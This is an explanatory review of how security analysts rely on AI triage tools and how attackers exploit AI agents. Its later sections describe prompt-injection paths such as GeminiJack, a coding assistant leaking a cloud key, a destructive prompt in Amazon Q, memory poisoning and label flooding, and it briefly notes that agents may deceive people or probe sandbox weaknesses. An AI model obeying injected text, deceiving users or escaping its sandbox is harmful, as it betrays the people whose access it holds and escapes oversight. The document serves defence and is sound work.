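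Analysts in the blind group were not told about the AI. To isolate the effect of choosing which emails analysts see, Bono applied the same filter to this group's answers and compared them with the aware group's. He attributed 83 per cent of the 6.5-fold gain to removing the emails that the agent had cleared and 17 per cent to the analysts' knowledge of the agent, its verdicts and its reasons. The trial can't separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the reasons, since the aware group received both.

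This speed may lead analysts to miss more attacks. At the planted error rates, recall was 70 per cent with automatic closing and 79 per cent in the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated a drop of 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and he concluded that the agent raised productivity without reducing protection. But he had set out to test whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work, and the result was too inconclusive to show that it did.

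Bono also argued that analysts gain little from reviewing the emails that the agent clears, since they tend to agree with it. But analysts in his control group, who saw no verdicts, caught 83 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly cleared, compared with 54 per cent in the aware group. A SOC could therefore send analysts a random sample of cleared emails with the verdicts hidden. They might catch fewer in practice, because Bono made his planted misses from emails that the real agent had recognised as malicious, and an email that fools the agent may fool people too.

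### What a verdict is worth when attacks are rare

The accuracy rates that Bono gave the aware group apply to a queue in which one email in five is malicious. In that queue, the agent caught four of the five malicious emails, a detection rate of 80 per cent, and flagged one of the 20 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

Suppose an agent with the same two rates screens 100,000 emails, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious. It flags 80 of the 100 malicious emails and 4,995 (5 per cent) of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of its 5,075 "malicious" verdicts, or 1.6 per cent, are correct. An analyst who still expects 80 per cent of them to be correct is committing the base-rate fallacy, judging a signal while ignoring how rare the event is.

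Whether a 1.6 per cent chance justifies an investigation depends on the costs of a missed attack and a false alarm. Suppose a missed attack costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1. If an email has probability p of being malicious, closing it has an expected cost of 50p and escalating it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Escalation has the lower expected cost when p is greater than 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so at 1.6 per cent the "malicious" verdict alone no longer justifies it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* gives the general rule that the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

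| Share of emails that are malicious | Chance of an attack after a "malicious" verdict | Chance of an attack after a "not malicious" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 (the trial's queues) | 80% | 5% |
| 11 in 93 (the emails Bono sampled) | 68% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.002% |

The agent's verdict should change what the analyst does only if the threshold lies between the two probabilities in a table row. With a threshold of 2 per cent, no row meets this condition. In the first two rows, even an email the agent has cleared deserves a look, which is a reason not to close such emails automatically. In the last two, a flagged email needs more evidence before it deserves a look.

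That evidence can be quite weak. Suppose a newly registered sender address is twice as common among correctly flagged emails as among false alarms. Finding one raises the probability that the flag is correct from 1.6 to about 3.1 per cent, which is enough to justify escalation. A quick check like this may be more useful than debating at length how far to trust the agent.

Calibrated trust in a product has to change with how the product is used. An analyst who switches from reviewing staff-reported emails to reviewing all incoming mail should trust the same verdict much less, even though the software hasn't changed.

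### Whether pairs beat their better partner

We can also use Bono's error rates to compare the analysts, the agent and the two together. The figures below are averages for one queue of 25 emails, calculated from his rounded percentages. The last column counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 50.

| Who decides | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails flagged | Correct verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
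| Control analysts alone | 0.89 | 7.13 | 17.0 | 52 |
| Agent alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.0 | 51 |
| Aware analysts checking every email | 0.94 | 3.20 | 20.9 | 50 |
| Agent clearing emails, aware analysts checking the rest | 1.48 | 0.54 | 23.0 | 75 |

Analysts who checked every email with the agent's help reached more correct verdicts than analysts working alone, but fewer than the agent alone. They caught about half of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared, but overruled 14 per cent of its correct "not malicious" verdicts, or almost three emails per queue. Under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance.

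The ranking changes when misses are expensive. At 50 to 1, the first three arrangements cost nearly the same, and automatic closing looks worst because both the agent and the analyst can let an attack through. These costs exclude the analysts' time, and the difference in misses could be due to chance.

Other experiments show the same broad pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g), based on 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

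The same researchers had already found this gap in their 2024 meta-analysis of mostly older kinds of AI, with a loss of 0.23 against the better partner. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that average combined a gain of 0.46 when the person was better than the AI with a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. A person can correct a weaker AI's mistakes but can also overrule a stronger AI.

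Pairs did better in the newer data when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the division of work in the university SOC. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

AI agents selected the papers for *AutoAnalysis* and extracted the numbers from them. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions on whether to include a paper after full review. The results also varied widely between experiments. Removing outliers reduced the loss to 0.20 but did not reverse it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the pessimistic conclusion of the 2024 analysis neglects how people learn. A person who uses an AI for the first time in a one-hour experiment has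 little chance to learn where it fails.

One security study, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), did find that people and models performed better together than either did alone. In the study, 34 people classified emails with help from the language model Llama 2, and 24 people, none of them professional analysts, classified network records with help from GPT-4.

| Task | People alone (F1) | Model alone (F1) | Together (F1) |
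|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusions | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

On the intrusion task, recall rose from 59 to 75 per cent with the model's help, so participants missed fewer attacks. But each person judged only six emails or four network records, half of them with the model. The model's scores on its own are consistent with a test on the same few items. For example, its recall of 50 per cent on intrusions is what it would get by finding one of the two attacks, and finding the other would have doubled it. Everyone on the intrusion task worked without the model first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

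Tariq and colleagues counted how often participants switched to the model's advice when it differed from their first answer. On the phishing task, participants who began with a wrong answer accepted correct advice 14 times and rejected it 8 times, an under-reliance rate of 36 per cent. On the intrusion task, they accepted it 14 times and rejected it 6 times, a rate of 30 per cent. Participants abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice 3 times on the phishing task and 5 times on the intrusion task. On the phishing task, they were more likely to follow advice that sounded definite, even if it was wrong.

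### Confidence figures and explanations

A sensible way to help people decide when to rely on a machine is to have it display a confidence figure with each verdict. These figures are calibrated if they match how often the verdicts are right, so that 80 per cent of verdicts given with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Researchers check this by grouping verdicts by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy.

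To tell good verdicts from bad ones, an analyst needs an AI whose confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Calibration alone does not ensure this. An AI that is right 66 per cent of the time and always states 66 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives her no way to tell which verdicts to reject. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

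*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared several AIs that were each correct 66 per cent of the time but differed in AUC. When the AUC was higher, more participants ended up more accurate than both the AI and their own first answers. Each 0.1 increase in AUC added about two percentage points to the human-AI pair's accuracy relative to the better partner.

People can also learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants guessed over many rounds whether an AI's answer was right, using only its confidence figure. They improved even when the AI was consistently overconfident or underconfident, or when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. An analyst has fewer chances to learn if nobody reopens the alerts she closes, because she never finds out which of them were attacks.

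In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which cautious wording made people more sceptical of all answers, including correct ones, so they accepted fewer answers without becoming more accurate. In another study it reviews, people's decisions failed to improve because they struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about.

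*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* reports far larger effects, but its analysts were simulated by applying fixed rules to network records. One rule escalated an alert when a detection model's raw probability of attack was at least 70 per cent. Another did so when a calibrated probability was at least 9 per cent, the threshold when a miss is considered 10 times as bad as a false alarm. For one of the two detection models, the lower threshold cut misses from 32,490 to 2,286 and raised false alarms from 9,285 to 20,396, as lowering a threshold usually does. The simulation shows how much the choice of threshold matters, but it can't show whether a person who sees the calibrated probability would act on it.

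Explanations often raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, saw the AI's prediction and then saw an explanation. The explanation increased their confidence but did not improve their accuracy. In a study of 301 people in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Explanations do not always change confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a verdict, explanations of the AI's uncertainty and no explanation, and found no difference in confidence or in how much people said they relied on the AI.

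The type of explanation shown with a security alert may affect how accurately people judge it. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 analysts and 12 graduate students to judge simulated alerts. Participants were right 65 per cent of the time with a confidence display, 71 per cent with written reasons and 78 per cent with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the verdict. With a confidence display and optional written reasons, they were right 82 per cent of the time. Counterfactuals took the longest to use and required the most mental effort.

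Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these results preliminary. Each person judged only four alerts with each style, and no group worked without explanations. Her "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire about trust, so a higher score could just mean that people trusted the system more, whether or not the trust was warranted.

The most useful clue about when explanations help comes from five studies with 731 participants in total, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The screenshots in the university SOC met this condition. A fluent paragraph about why an email looks harmless may not meet it, because the reader still has to examine the email to know whether the paragraph is true.

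### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that interrupt automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three of these measures failed to reduce the bias.

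These measures also have drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. A SOC that asks analysts for an independent answer on every alert loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Forming an initial answer can also make people reluctant to change their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42 per cent. This makes a confident analyst less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to accept a correction when she is wrong.

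Kahn and colleagues used the answer-first method to test automation bias in a military setting. They compared 236 US Military Academy cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

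On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These shares count all trials, including those with correct advice. In trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated over-reliance at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

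Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups could still differ in other ways.

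The description of the adviser influenced the cadets more than it influenced the public. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' response was reasonable, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

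The figures for under-reliance are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, counting advice as followed only when a cadet changed their answer. But the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not under-reliance. It covers 516 trials, close to the 524 or so expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions). The experiment did not test errors of omission.

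### Whether skills decline with use

An analyst can make an independent check only while she still has the skill. The studies of security work were too short to show much about whether that skill fades. Bono's analysts worked through a single queue, and Tariq and colleagues tested their participants in sessions of 30 or 60 minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

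In the phishing task, Tariq and colleagues had some participants work with the model first and then alone. Their scores kept improving after the help ended, so the researchers suggested that a language model could serve as a training tool. However, three emails are a very short test, and people may have improved just with practice. Among those who classified network records, 40 per cent said they had learned a significant amount, but this was self-reported.

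Such impressions can be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2025 study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, which found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. Because both findings concern people acquiring knowledge, they make it plausible that junior analysts will learn less if an AI does their investigations, but they don't show that experienced analysts lose what they already know.

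A SOC could test this by having analysts triage a few alerts without AI every month and tracking their scores over time, ideally alongside those of colleagues who rarely use the tool. The alerts would need known answers and would have to include some attacks, because grading analysts against the AI's answers would miss any mistakes they share with it.

The decline could be hard to see without such a test. In the earlier example, the AI and the analyst together miss 2 of every 100 malicious emails. If her own detection rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the pair misses 4, which a manager might not notice. When the AI is unavailable, she misses 40 instead of 20.

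## How attackers use an agent's inputs and borrowed authority

In the experiments on reliance, the AI's mistakes were either accidental or planted by researchers. An attacker can also cause mistakes by writing something the AI will read. If the AI is an agent, the attacker can cause more than a wrong verdict, because the agent can open files, send mail and delete records with access rights that someone has lent it.

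An agent is a new kind of target because it has a clerk's access and acts on plain-language instructions, but has no dependable way to tell whose instructions they are. An ordinary mail program also handles text from strangers, but it does only what its programmers decided in advance, such as displaying or filing the text. A clerk can do far more with her account, but she knows that one supplier has no right to give her orders about another supplier's files.

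### From outside text to an authorised action

Suppose the accounts clerk has an assistant that summarises her mail, looks up supplier contracts and sends replies from her account. An attack begins when outside text reaches the assistant. Email is the obvious route, but the text can also arrive in web pages, the results of other tools, or security logs. Logs are a route because outsiders choose some of what they record, such as the username in a failed login.

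The assistant's software then joins the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the email into a single prompt. David C explained why this is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and it has no separate channel for instructions. If the email contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may follow it as though the clerk had written it.

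He contrasted this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a box meant for, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the surname separate from the command so that the database never runs the surname as a command. Developers can put labels around an email to mark it as data, but the labels are just more text in the prompt, and the model may still follow instructions in the email.

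Finally, the software around the model turns its output into an action, such as opening a contract and emailing it to an outside address. The software sends the request with the clerk's credentials, so the file server confirms that she may open the contract and logs that she did. The attacker hasn't stolen a password or installed any software, and the log entry looks like an authorised user doing her job.

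*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical case. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action, so the company is slow to notice.

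### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem, called the confused deputy, long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its access on behalf of someone who has less. Suppose a company's backup program can read every file, and any employee can ask it to copy a file to a folder. An employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks for a copy in her own folder. If the program checks only its own rights, she gets the file.

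The usual remedy is to check the permissions of whoever made the request, and this can work for AI agents too. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. Checking the employee's permissions would have protected the logs.

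The same check fails with the invoice. The clerk did ask her assistant to deal with the email, and she is allowed to open the contracts. To block the theft, the file server would need a reliable sign that the idea of sending a contract came from the email, and the request contains none.

David C described language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. He argued that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model. He advised designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

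### Three capabilities and a path to theft

The clerk's assistant can leak a contract because it can read private files, read outside content and send data out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term SC Media uses in the title of *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*. An attacker needs all three abilities to steal a file through the assistant, so removing any one of them blocks this attack.

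| Capability removed | New limit on the assistant | Why the theft fails | What the clerk loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private files | It sees only the incoming message | It has no secrets to send | It can't compare an invoice's bank details with the contract |
| Reading outside content | It sees only text that staff wrote | The attacker's text never reaches it | It can't summarise supplier mail or check invoices |
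| Sending data out | It shows drafts on her screen but can't send mail or contact websites | The contract gets no further than her screen | She has to send every reply, and none go out overnight |

For this clerk, the third removal is probably the least disruptive, since the assistant can still read invoices and compare them with contracts. An assistant that researches suppliers on the web could more easily do without the private files.

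Each capability is harder to remove than it looks from the table. Blocking the assistant from the contracts folder does not end its access to private data if it can still search the clerk's old mail. Outside text also gets into internal folders whenever somebody saves a supplier's PDF there.

Agents can leak data by routes other than email. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions, then sent pieces of code and a cloud access key to an outside web address. The default settings of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, already allowed that destination.

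Dividing the job between two agents doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose one agent reads the mail and another reads contracts and sends replies, so neither has all three capabilities. If the first passes a free-text summary to the second, the summary can still include the attacker's instruction. Passing only a supplier number, a date and an amount, each in a fixed format, leaves much less room for an instruction.

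Removing an agent's ability to send data doesn't stop an attacker from using it to destroy data. According to Help Net Security, a July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, contained a prompt with instructions to delete files, shut down cloud servers and remove cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later.

The Agents Rule of Two, which SC Media also describes, covers this kind of harm. Under the rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. Deleting a server counts as a change, even though no data leaves. The rule is hard to follow because the most useful agents tend to do all three. SC Media notes that companies' trial projects have failed when the restrictions left an agent with too little to do.

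### GeminiJack

The GeminiJack case shows the three capabilities together in a product companies were using. Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses, could search an organisation's own documents. According to Help Net Security, an attacker could put instructions in a Google Doc or a calendar entry. When a search later retrieved that item, the instructions caused data to be sent to a system outside the organisation.

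The person searching only had to ask an ordinary question to trigger the attack, because the item with the hidden instructions was already in the organisation's data. "Outside content" therefore has to mean any text that an outsider could have written, wherever it is stored. A calendar invitation from a stranger is still outside content after it appears in an employee's calendar.

Google responded by separating Vertex AI Search, one of its search products, from Gemini Enterprise. Help Net Security lists GeminiJack among proof-of-concept examples, so GeminiJack is evidence that the attack path existed in a real product, but not that criminals used it.

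There is some evidence of attempts outside the laboratory. SC Media reports that Google researchers searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found injected instructions ranging from pranks to attempts to extract data. Malicious attempts rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure does not measure how many succeeded, and SC Media says the best-known examples are still research demonstrations.

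### Corrupted memory and feedback

An injected instruction can outlast the current task if the agent saves what it reads. The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit organisation, warns that injected text can persist in an agent's database across sessions and reach other applications that use the database. One of its examples, reported by Help Net Security, is a demonstration called Morris II, in which an AI email assistant stored a malicious email in the database it consulted when writing. The assistant then generated new emails that contained the same malicious prompt along with sensitive information. Deleting the original email from the inbox would not remove the stored copy.

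False information in an agent's memory can also do damage even when it contains no instructions. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study, ClashEval, in which models replaced their own correct answer with incorrect retrieved content in more than 60 per cent of cases. They did so less often when the error was less plausible, so false records are more dangerous when they are believable.

In a SOC, analysts' decisions can become part of an agent's memory. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that works as an analyst's apprentice. The analyst corrects the agent's mistakes and explains why they are wrong. Developers can then add these corrections to the agent's instructions, use them for further training or store them as past cases for the agent to search.

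In the university SOC, such an agent could learn from the analysts that students' tunnels are usually harmless. It would then raise fewer false alarms, but it would also be more likely to dismiss an intruder who used the same kind of tunnel.

An attacker can exploit such learning without fooling any analyst. Suppose an AI system estimates the risk of a file-sharing invitation from similar past tickets. It has 20 of them, each from a different sender, and 5 were malicious, so it puts the risk at 25 per cent. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sending a ticket to an analyst is 9.1 per cent, so the next invitation goes to an analyst. The attacker then has 36 harmless invitations sent. Analysts correctly close them all, so an audit of the labels would find no mistakes. But the share of malicious tickets falls to 5 in 56, or 8.9 per cent, and the system starts closing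 these invitations by itself.

Provenance, a record of where each entry came from, makes this attack harder. If the 36 invitations came from one sender and the system counts each sender once, the share is 5 in 21, or 24 per cent, and invitations still go to an analyst. The attacker would need 36 different senders to get the same effect.

Provenance also helps with the clean-up, because defenders who identify a malicious sender can find and delete every stored ticket from that sender. If developers have already trained the model on those tickets, they also have to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping earlier versions for this kind of recovery.

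### False assurances from a trusted tool

An agent also takes in the output of other software, such as a scanner's report that a file is clean. That output may be wrong because the scanner is poor, its information is out of date or an attacker has tampered with it. *Trusting the Tool*, published by two researchers in October 2026, reports an experiment on how language models handle such errors when they look for security flaws in code.

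The researchers used pairs of functions, which are small units of a program. One function in each pair had a known vulnerability, and the other was the fixed version. They built a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it, to write notes on each function, which might include that a certain line checks whether a number is within the permitted range. A language model then read the code and the notes, and judged whether the function was vulnerable.

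Each model judged the same functions with true notes and with false ones, and some models also judged them with no notes. A false note was either a *false assurance* that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked or a *false alarm* that a fixed function lacked a check it contained. The model could detect either kind by reading the code. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

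The first two table columns give the share of vulnerable functions that each model caught, first with true notes and then with false assurances about the same operations. The last two columns compare true notes with false alarms for fixed functions.

| Model | Vulnerable, true notes | Vulnerable, false assurance | Fixed, true notes | Fixed, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
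| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed 10 vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught one that it had missed with them. False alarms made it more accurate. When a note claimed that a check was missing, the model tended to look for the check, find it and classify the function as safe. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

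These percentages can hide how far a model follows the notes, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move in that direction. The researchers therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

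Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

For deepseek-chat, "safe" verdicts on vulnerable functions rose from 25 to 36 per cent, a shift of +0.11. "Vulnerable" verdicts on fixed functions fell from 33 to 21 per cent, a shift of −0.12. The asymmetry is 0.11 − (−0.12) = 0.23. (This calculation assumes that the model gave a verdict every time.)

The researchers devised this measure after seeing their first results, so they fixed their prediction and method before testing seven more models. The average asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. Four of the seven models caught significantly fewer vulnerable functions when given false assurances, with detection rates falling by 13 to 19 percentage points.

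The models' written answers suggest a reason. In them, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances. So it could usually detect a false assurance but often did not check. Similarly, false reassurance misled Bono's phishing analysts much more clearly than false alarms did.

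Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on vulnerable functions by 18 points in the first set, but the gain on new functions was only 8 points, which could have been chance. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. Showing a model where each memory entry came from may therefore not protect an agent's memory. Provenance may be more useful if ordinary software acts on it, as in the rule that counts each sender once.

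Checking every note in a separate step and then showing the model which claims the code contradicted worked best. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and not statistically significant. The extra step doubles the number of calls to the model.

The notes came from the researchers' own tool, and the models saw each function in isolation, so the size of the effect could differ in a working SOC. Studies of deliberate deception have had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* cites one in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers, and another in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in 100 samples.

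### What national cyber agencies advise

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He advised buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop it, and suggested that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. His argument is about current models, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data.

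Later guidance from the agencies is consistent with his view. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced the six agencies' joint guidance on 1 May. In it, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe controls on an agent's inputs as a partial remedy for prompt injection and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They do not say whether prompt injection can be eliminated. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the NCSC, in interim advice published on 20 August, told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model.

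In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

Developers use filters to detect injected text, or train models to prioritise legitimate instructions. According to SC Media, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 such defences, and human attackers got past all of them. The attackers could adapt to each defence, whereas many evaluations replay a fixed list of known attacks.

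An attacker can get past a good filter by persisting. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of malicious messages and each message has an independent chance of getting through. An attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. With 500 messages, his chance is over 99 per cent, and it is higher still if he learns from each failure. David C recommends watching for an agent's failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining his approach.

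### Limits outside the model

If the model will sometimes follow the wrong person, the surrounding software has to limit what happens next. The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. One way to apply it is to allow an action only if it falls within three sets of rights:

Allowed = what the person may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task requires

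Suppose a clerk can open 40,000 files, her assistant's role covers 3,000 supplier files, and checking one invoice requires 12 of them. If the file server lets the assistant open only files that meet all three conditions, an instruction injected through an email can reach 12 files instead of 40,000. Even a persuasive instruction can't widen that access, because the server checks each request without using the email's contents.

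The limit works only if the file server can distinguish the assistant from the clerk, so the assistant needs its own identity. The log can then show that the assistant opened a contract on the clerk's behalf during a particular task. The company can also shut off the assistant without locking the clerk out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs that record their actions.

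Access also has to expire. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's August advice favours short-lived credentials. An attacker has far less time to use a stolen key that lasts an hour than one that lasts 90 days. For a similar reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want systems to check permission at every request. If a system checks only when the agent starts, the agent keeps its access even after an attacker compromises it.

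None of this stops the assistant from sending those 12 files to the wrong person. To prevent that, the software can check each proposed action against fixed rules. One rule might let the assistant send a contract only to the address already on the supplier's record. If an injected instruction gives a different address, the software blocks the transfer, whatever justification the model generates.

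In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, the model proposes actions and a separate program decides which to carry out. SC Media considers it a particularly strong defence in theory, but found no version ready for everyday use and no mainstream agent software that had adopted it.

David C endorsed a simpler rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. Once the clerk's assistant opens the invoice, it can do only what the supplier could do, such as submit another invoice or read the company's public payment terms. This prevents the theft, but the assistant can no longer compare the invoice with the contract, which was much of its purpose. According to The Record, the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

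The network can enforce limits too. The NCSC advises running higher-risk agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and blocking all connections except those the task needs. The exceptions need care, because in the Antigravity demonstration the data left through a destination that the default settings allowed. The NCSC also warns that an agent may discover weaknesses in the sandbox, so somebody has to monitor the agent and be able to cut it off at once.

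The agencies recommend human approval for actions that are harmful or hard to reverse, which helps only if the person understands the action. They publish no measurements of how much any of these limits reduces successful attacks. The main argument for the limits is that a file server or a mail rule enforces them without interpreting the attacker's text.

Fixed rules also can't catch a harmful action that looks like a normal one. The clerk's assistant needs permission to mark invoices as genuine because that is part of its job. If text in a fake invoice leads the assistant to mark it as genuine, the clerk may pay it, even though the assistant opened only permitted files and sent nothing outside the company.

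## How false advice from the machine misleads people

If a fake invoice leads a clerk's machine assistant to call it genuine, the attacker still needs that advice to persuade the clerk to pay. Whether he succeeds depends partly on things that a test of the assistant alone can't measure, such as how well she knows the supplier, how busy she is and how often the assistant has been right before.

Prompt injection is only one cause of false advice. An attacker may control the software that writes or displays the advice. An AI agent can also deceive people without an attacker if doing so helps it finish its task.

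### Measuring the joint decision

Most research on attacks against AI checks only whether the attacker changed the model's output. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argued that when a person makes the final decision, researchers should measure that decision. They called an attack that fools the model "only halfway successful".

Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, to see how often researchers had considered the people using the AI. They filtered the list by keyword and by similarity of wording, checked the results by hand, and found nine papers that dealt meaningfully with those people. The filter could have missed relevant papers, but even ten times as many would be only about 1 per cent of the list.

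A small model error can do more harm than a large one if people fail to notice it. Suppose a clerk uses an AI assistant to check invoices. If it reads an £800 invoice as £800,000, she notices at once and loses a minute. If it instead confirms an attacker's account number that differs from the supplier's by one digit, and she follows its advice, the whole payment goes to the attacker.

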